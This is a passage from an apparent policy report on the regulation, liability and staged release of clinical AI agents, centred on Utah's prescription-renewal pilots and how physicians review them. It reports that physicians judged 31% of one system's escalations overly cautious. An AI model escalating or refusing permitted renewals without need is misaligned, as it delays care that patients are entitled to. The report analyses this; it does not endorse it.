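State laws typically require a licensed person to do the work. Perrone (2026) notes in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Outside Utah's waiver, an agent that renews prescriptions therefore generally needs a licensed prescriber to issue them, or at least a protocol under which state law lets someone else do so.

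Illinois has one of the strictest laws on AI therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and to draft treatment plans that they then review and approve. But the AI must not make therapeutic decisions by itself or communicate therapeutically with clients, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

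The supervised design that worked in the Therabot trial would therefore probably be illegal in Illinois, because the chatbot spoke to patients directly. The law may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy, even though the evidence for its safety is weaker. The law does stop companies from selling untested software as therapy. It would protect patients better if it also allowed systems that have passed good trials and have clinicians monitoring them.

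Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 489 has barred developers and operators of AI systems from using titles, letters or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing the system's advice. The ban covers what a chatbot writes as well as advertising, so a chatbot that calls itself "Dr." could put its developer in breach even if every answer is correct. Developers should test whether their systems do this in long conversations, since a patient may ask the system to play a doctor.

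An earlier California law, Assembly Bill 3030, requires clinics to label messages that generative AI has written about a patient's care, and to explain how to reach a person. A message is exempt if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. Evidence that doctors often send faulty drafts unedited suggests that patients don't always get the careful review the exemption relies on.

California's Senate Bill 243 regulates companion chatbots, which build a continuing relationship with the user. Since January 2026, it has required their operators to have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. The law may apply to a service that never claims to be therapy, so it fills part of the gap that the Illinois law leaves.

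### The European Union

EU device law has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a professional can review. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled in the *Snitem* case that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. If the pharmacist's interaction checker uses a patient's data, it could therefore be exempt in the United States but regulated as a device in the EU.

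The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies such software mainly by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious decline in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Too much simvastatin can in rare cases cause severe muscle damage, so a developer might have to argue over the class of even a simple checker. An independent body has to assess any product in class IIa or above before it is sold.

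AI that is a medical device and needs this independent assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its developers will have to manage risks, keep technical records, build in automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals will have to assign competent people to that oversight, who must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to override or stop the system.

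The AI Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states have backed August 2, 2028 as the new date. Existing device rules apply in the meantime.

Device approval would not be enough for the renewal agent. EU medicines law defines a prescription as one issued by "a professional person qualified to do so", and member states decide who qualifies. A developer could more easily offer an agent that prepares renewals for a doctor to issue.

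### Who answers for a wrong answer

Suppose the pharmacist's software wrongly reports that amlodipine and simvastatin don't interact. The pharmacist dispenses both, and the woman suffers muscle damage. To win a lawsuit in the United States, she would usually have to show that a reasonably careful pharmacist would have caught the problem. That would not be hard, because simvastatin's label limits the dose for patients taking amlodipine. The doctor who prescribed 40 mg of simvastatin may share the blame, and so may the doctor's and pharmacist's employers.

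The software's error is a weak defence for the pharmacist, because the software was exempt from device regulation on the basis that its user would not rely primarily on its recommendations. Developers typically make the same point in their terms of use. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, said in 2024 that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

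This rule gives clinicians a reason to check, but it also relies on checking that they often do badly, as the trial of planted errors in Pakistan showed. If a hospital gives a pharmacist 20 seconds for each answer, it seems fairer for the hospital to bear much of the cost. A clinician who ignores good advice could also face a claim. As these tools become common, a patient's lawyer may ask why a doctor dismissed a correct red alert.

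Patients can also sue the developer, but American courts have not agreed on when software is a "product" subject to product liability law. If it isn't, the patient generally has to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult without access to its tests. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, an injured patient has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

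### Who answers for an agent's act

Suppose the renewal agent never asks about new medicines and sends the amlodipine prescription itself. No clinician made the decision, and the agent has no licence to revoke and no money to pay damages. The woman might sue the developer for designing the questions badly, the clinic for letting the agent prescribe, or the pharmacist for missing the interaction. If the agent had instead flagged the simvastatin and a doctor had ignored the message, the doctor would bear much more of the responsibility.

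The AMA's policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage the risk of system failures and must accept the liability, including by carrying insurance. This is a sensible starting point, because the developer can fix a fault for every patient at once. But developers shouldn't be liable for risks they couldn't control, such as those a clinic creates when it switches off a safety check or uses the agent for a drug outside its approved list.

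The two physicians' positions are compatible when a doctor either makes a real decision or makes none. They conflict when a doctor approves forty renewals with one click. The doctor's name is on every prescription, so the developer can argue that a human decided, even though the doctor had no practical chance to catch the error. In such cases, whoever controls the workflow should be responsible. At FDA's advisory meeting, Chase Chick, who runs a company with a counselling app, argued that regulations must require enough licensed staff for the number of users, and that licence holders should answer for failing to meet those duties. Holding licence holders responsible would be unfair to an employee who can't set the staffing level.

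Official authorisation may also make it harder for patients to recover damages. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned FDA's advisers that companies could use it to protect themselves from liability. The protection depends on the type of authorisation. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, full premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. A 510(k) clearance like UpDoc's generally does not, because FDA compares the product with an existing one and does not fully review its safety.

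Insurers have begun to treat AI risks separately. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Doctronic, however, has said it has malpractice cover for its AI. A clinic could be uninsured for an AI's errors if its malpractice insurer covers only decisions by named clinicians and its general policy excludes AI. McGuireWoods advises healthcare providers to review their malpractice cover and their contracts with vendors.

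The contract should state who pays for a design fault, a wrong setting and a missed escalation, and require the developer to carry enough insurance to pay what it has promised. It should also give the clinic the agent's logs and advance notice of any change to the model. Without the logs, the clinic and the woman may both be unable to show whether the agent asked about her other medicines.

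## Releasing an agent in stages: Utah's prescribing pilots

Even with a careful contract, a clinic can't know in advance how often a new agent will make serious mistakes, because rare errors appear only after thousands of cases. A staged release limits how many patients are exposed to those mistakes while the clinic learns how common they are. At first, clinicians approve each of the agent's actions, and the operator relaxes that check as evidence builds up.

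Utah has published unusually detailed documents on how it releases prescribing agents in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a rule for one company if the agency that enforces it agrees. In October 2025, the office and Utah's licensing division signed such an agreement with Doctronic. Doctronic's prescription renewal service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it in January 2026.

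### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title. Suppose the woman on amlodipine uses the service.

1. Doctronic tells her that she is dealing with an AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside service, so that nobody can collect the same drug through several accounts.
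2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers. If it can't, it turns her away with an email address for technical support.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician licensed in Utah.
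4. It carries out an eight-part assessment. This covers exactly what she takes and how, what condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, interactions with her other medicines, recent changes in her health (including any overdue lab tests), allergies, and related symptoms.
5. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the prescription to her pharmacy. Otherwise it escalates the case to a physician.

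The system could find the simvastatin at the fourth step. The contract requires a review of all her current medicines, but doesn't specify whether the list of medicines must come from the pharmacy records or from her. If it comes from her and she forgets the new tablet, the interaction check will miss it even if the check itself works correctly. An evaluator should therefore test cases in which a drug appears in the pharmacy records but not in the patient's answers.

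The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Her pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a physician. Her own doctor may not hear about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, though it sends its refill data to Surescripts.

The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. It can renew only the drugs on a list that originally had 192 entries. Many are fairly safe, such as vitamin D and antacids, but the list also included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. The state has since removed flecainide and a headache remedy containing butalbital, a sedative that can be habit-forming.

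### The three phases

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review | Measures added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Approval rate, concordance rate and technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

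In phase one, the system chooses its own questions, but a physician decides whether the patient gets the drug. The system becomes fully agentic in phase two, when the prescription goes out before a physician reviews it.

The contract names these measures but sets no passing scores. One of them, the share of requests the system approves, could reward a company for approving too many.

The state has since made the move to phase two harder. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions of its own to advance, and the office must still approve the move. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the contract, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before every group has advanced.

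The pilot is probably still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* placed it there seven months after launch. The office's answers, which are recent enough to cover a pilot approved in October 2026, don't mention any group advancing. The contract's first 12 months ended in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as running on December 1, so the state has presumably extended the contract.

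Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample of cases, but the contract requires physicians to review all of them. A 10% sample of 1,000 patients would leave 900 unchecked just after the system starts prescribing on its own.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a lab result, about the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

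| System's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87 |

The system does seem to separate easier cases from harder ones. Physicians objected to 9% of the renewals it recommended. If it had approved everything, they would have objected to about 26%, assuming they would have renewed the 87 prescriptions they thought it escalated unnecessarily.

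The results are weaker evidence of safety because the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it. They also judged each case on the information the system had gathered. If that information left out the simvastatin, a physician could agree with the renewal and the case would count as a success.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But the second physician apparently saw only cases in which the first had asked for more information. The second might have objected to some of the renewals the first approved, so the 91% figure is more informative.

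Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months after the launch, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the disagreements and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about convenience, round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

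Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video and chat visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. When experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses, they judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1%. Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors. Treatment plans almost always matched even though diagnoses differed in almost a fifth of cases, which suggests either that many of the conditions share a treatment or that the standard for a match was loose. Treating a new complaint, such as a sore throat, is also a different task from renewing a prescription. A patient renewing a blood-pressure drug may feel well and have a problem that only a blood test would reveal.

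### What the phases can show

The $3/n$ rule for cases with no errors gives these limits, at 95% confidence:

| Cases reviewed with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 2,250 (250 in each of nine groups) | 0.13% | 13 |

Phase one can therefore reveal a system that often makes dangerous mistakes, but it can't show that such mistakes are rare enough for unsupervised use. These limits also assume that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 30%, roughly the share physicians caught in the experiment with faulty draft replies, the limit after 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to 4%.

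Cases from the same patient aren't fully independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. A system that misses a patient's kidney disease may repeat the mistake on all three renewals, and a simple patient it handles well may count as three successes. The office's newer rule counts prescriptions, so it should also set a minimum number of patients.

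Even a large number of renewals may provide little evidence about a particular drug. If a drug accounts for one in 500 requests, there is about a 61% chance that it won't appear in 250 renewals. Evaluating drugs in separate groups helps, but one common drug may still supply most of a group's evidence, and several rare drugs may advance to the next stage with it.

Phase three is even less likely to reveal rare errors. If the service renewed 5,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 had a serious error, a 10% sample would have only a 39% chance of including any of that month's errors ($1 - 0.999^{500}$). The chance of catching at least one would reach 95% after six months, by which time about 30 patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal. If physicians reviewed only 5%, the minimum in the contract, reaching 95% would take a year, and about 60 patients would have received a seriously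 wrong renewal by then.

A high plausible error rate doesn't necessarily mean the service is worse than ordinary care, because doctors' offices also renew prescriptions in bulk without looking closely at each patient. Comparing the two requires measuring ordinary renewals in the same way. The state could mix some ordinary renewals into the reviewers' queue without telling reviewers which ones came from the AI.

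### The call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter calling for Utah to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep renewing without that judgment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had heard about the agreement only once the system was live.

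The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that the system's eight-part assessment covered the board's clinical concerns, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The state invited the board to examine the data and future proposals, but also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

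The state had a good case for continuing phase one, since suspending it would have stopped the state from collecting evidence while patients had the most protection. But the board was worried about renewals without a physician's approval, and the safety of phase one doesn't address that concern. Public Citizen (2026) supported the board in May. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group, which would have been more useful before the launch. They have a lot of work to do, because the State of Utah, in a presentation to the board titled *Healthcare AI*, asks for help with about 40 new proposals.

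In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, raised the more precise objection that a high concordance rate doesn't by itself establish that a system is safe to use independently. The college said Utah should also measure whether the system misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It opposes any move to autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe.

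The state's presentation partly answers this by reporting that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. This is a sensible standard for judgment calls, such as whether a blood test from 11 months ago is recent enough, because a system shouldn't be held to 99% agreement if two good doctors agree only 91% of the time. But the standard can't detect errors that the system and its reviewers share, and the college is right that these need a separate test. A clinician could re-interview a sample of patients from scratch and compare their answers with what the system recorded.

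### How much of the record the system should see

Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not why a doctor prescribed it or what the last blood test showed. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should also have to obtain the patient's electronic health record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office accepts that the record could reveal falling kidney function, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. It also concedes that such information matters most in long-term care, which is what the pilot covers.

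The memo sets out three options:

- **Require it.** Doctronic could renew a drug only after retrieving the record or after the patient had a free video appointment with one of its clinicians.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend one of these by the second visit, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- **Leave the pilot unchanged.**

The office recommended encouraging a full record rather than requiring one, mainly because other services already renew prescriptions without it. Telehealth companies do so routinely, and Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. A strict requirement could also exclude people with no regular doctor, an estimated 22% of adults in Utah, who may need the service most.

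The concern about access is reasonable. The comparison with other services is weaker, because a pharmacist's emergency refill is meant to cover a gap, whereas the pilot could replace several ordinary reviews in a row. The memo acknowledges that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face.

The memo also defends its choice on the ground that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring, but the list doesn't exclude all of them. It includes levothyroxine, for which doctors regularly check thyroid levels, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium dangerously. The memo itself later proposes requiring a current lab result to renew some drugs on the list.

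Those drug-by-drug conditions are the best part of the memo. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations, and refer any "yes" to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days, and the patient would see a physician at about 90 days and then twice a year. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, Doctronic would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. The same approach would resolve the question about records. The relevant part of the record would be required wherever a missing result could make a renewal dangerous, and only encouraged elsewhere. The woman on amlodipine could then renew without a full record, provided the system checked her other drugs.

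### Legion, Nolla and the missing doctor

Utah's later agreements are stricter in some ways. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or controlled substances. It has the same two groups of 250 and 1,000 requests as Doctronic, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set passing scores for it. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of decisions in the first group and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's early agreement rate of 91% is well below both, though Legion's narrower list of drugs may make agreement easier.

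Nolla Health's system goes further by starting treatment. Under an agreement announced on October 5, 2026, it can diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe creams and gels. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The system can't prescribe pills, and it must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

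In the first stage of Utah's acne pilot, two physicians licensed in the state must approve every prescription before the pharmacy receives it, which is more review than most patients get from an ordinary clinic. The headline of Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) is therefore wrong about how the pilot begins. Vohnoutka's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) has a more accurate headline, because the patient doesn't have to see a doctor.

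The headlines could become more accurate later. If physicians agree with at least 95% of prescriptions over hundreds of cases, and the system never misses a condition that requires it to stop, Nolla can apply to have physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they are issued. In the third stage, physicians review at least 10% of cases each month, along with every reported harm.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
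| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Diagnose acne and start treatment |
| Review before issue | One physician | One physician | Two physicians |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed stops |
| Later review | All of the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | All of the next 1,000 requests, then monthly samples | Weekly, then at least 10% a month |

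Nolla's lower threshold is defensible even though starting a treatment usually takes more judgment than continuing one. A wrong acne cream typically causes irritation, and the patient can stop using it. Two reviewers should also help. If each catches 80% of errors, together they catch 96%, but only if they work independently, so the state should keep the reviews separate.

The office also seems to have learned from Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memo called for removing the first clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, its contract with Nolla, bars such disclaimers from the start. But it lets Nolla advertise products to patients while they use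 the system if it labels the advertisements and discloses who paid for them, which is a poor arrangement for a service that also decides what to prescribe.

### A name on the prescription

Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed physician's name. In its FAQ, the office presents this as a safeguard and states that the licensing standards for those physicians "are untouched". But under Doctronic's contract, the licensing division won't enforce certain rules on professional conduct against a clinician who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but once the system sends renewals by itself, a physician's name on a prescription won't show that anyone considered the case.

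Utah may soon define review more strictly. On November 24, 2026, the office published a draft law under which a review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and can change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic explains that the draft rules out checking only a sample of outputs, checking them afterwards, and letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it. It also rules out review by someone with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

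By this standard, phases two and three of Doctronic's pilot have no meaningful review. Such systems could operate only under an agreement with the state, and whoever controls them could face a malpractice claim as a healthcare provider would, a liability that no agreement could waive. The draft is open for comment and may change, but it would stop companies from describing a monthly sample as if a doctor were overseeing each patient.

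### When to give an agent more freedom

A hospital should first decide what rate of serious errors it could accept, and then calculate how many cases it needs. By the same $3/n$ rule, a limit of one serious error in 1,000 amlodipine renewals requires about 3,000 cases without one, and a limit of one in 10,000 renewals of a blood thinner requires about 30,000. Few pilots will reach 30,000 cases, so a clinician should probably keep approving blood thinner renewals in advance.

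The hospital should set passing scores before it sees any results, including a separate one for serious errors. Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases. If physicians disagreed with a system 3% of the time, it would still pass about one time in eight, and all four allowed disagreements could be about dangerous renewals. It would be useful to add Nolla's rule that the system must never miss a mandatory stop.

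The evidence applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests after physicians found it overly cautious. This could spare patients some unnecessary delays, but the newly approved requests would be the ones the old version classed as doubtful. After such a change, the hospital should run the new version on stored cases and have clinicians approve the additional renewals until new results are available. Otherwise the company could pass the test with a cautious system and then release one that approves requests more readily. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, warns of a broader problem that TechTarget calls "scope creep," in which a vendor may be able to change a system significantly once it is in use, with less scrutiny than the system faced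 at first.

Reviewers shouldn't work for the company whose product they are judging. Utah has moved toward this by starting an independent review of Doctronic's figures, and it announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots in October (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### When to pause

Nolla has to report any severe harm, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and the report triggers an immediate return to full physician review. This is a good rule because nobody has to prove first that the system was at fault. Once a hospital knows the cause, it could narrow the review requirement, for example to one drug if the error came from a wrong dose limit.

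Less dramatic problems need a numerical trigger. Suppose reviewers normally disagree with 3% of decisions, or about 15 in a monthly sample of 500. If the hospital pauses the service whenever they disagree with 25 or more, it will pause unnecessarily in about 1% of months. If the disagreement rate doubles, each monthly sample will have about an 85% chance of triggering a pause. A lower trigger would detect problems sooner but interrupt the service more often.

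A pause works only if enough clinicians are available to review every renewal. At three minutes each, 5,000 renewals take 250 hours a month. A clinic that has cut staff because the agent reduced their work can't return to full review, and it will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss the warning. Clinics should therefore keep clinicians on call.

### What to monitor after release

Doctronic must tell the state about any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". But a patient who bleeds on a blood thinner will go to an emergency room, and the doctors there may not know that an AI renewed the drug, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Doctronic should call a random sample of patients after a month to ask about new symptoms and hospital visits, and the state could compare renewals with insurance claims. Alerting the patient's own doctor to each renewal would take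 little effort and might reveal errors that the sample misses.

The monthly sample should include both random cases and risky ones, such as patients taking blood thinners or several interacting drugs. The operator should report the two groups separately, because combining them would make the overall error rate look worse than it is.

Escalations need monitoring too. If their share falls from 28% to 15%, the system may have improved, its patients may have become healthier, or someone may have lowered its standards to save physicians' time. Reviewing a sample of newly approved cases would help show which happened. The operator should also count people who give up partway or fail the identity check, and check whether they got their drugs some other way.

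Finally, the state should measure whether patients benefit. The case for the pilot is that faster renewals will prevent missed doses, so the state should compare how regularly similar patients collect their tablets with and without the service. People who choose an AI renewal may be unusually organised or have unusually poor access to care, which would distort a simple comparison. If demand exceeds the number of places during a staged release, the state could allocate places by lottery, which would allow a fair comparison between patients who got a place and those who did not.
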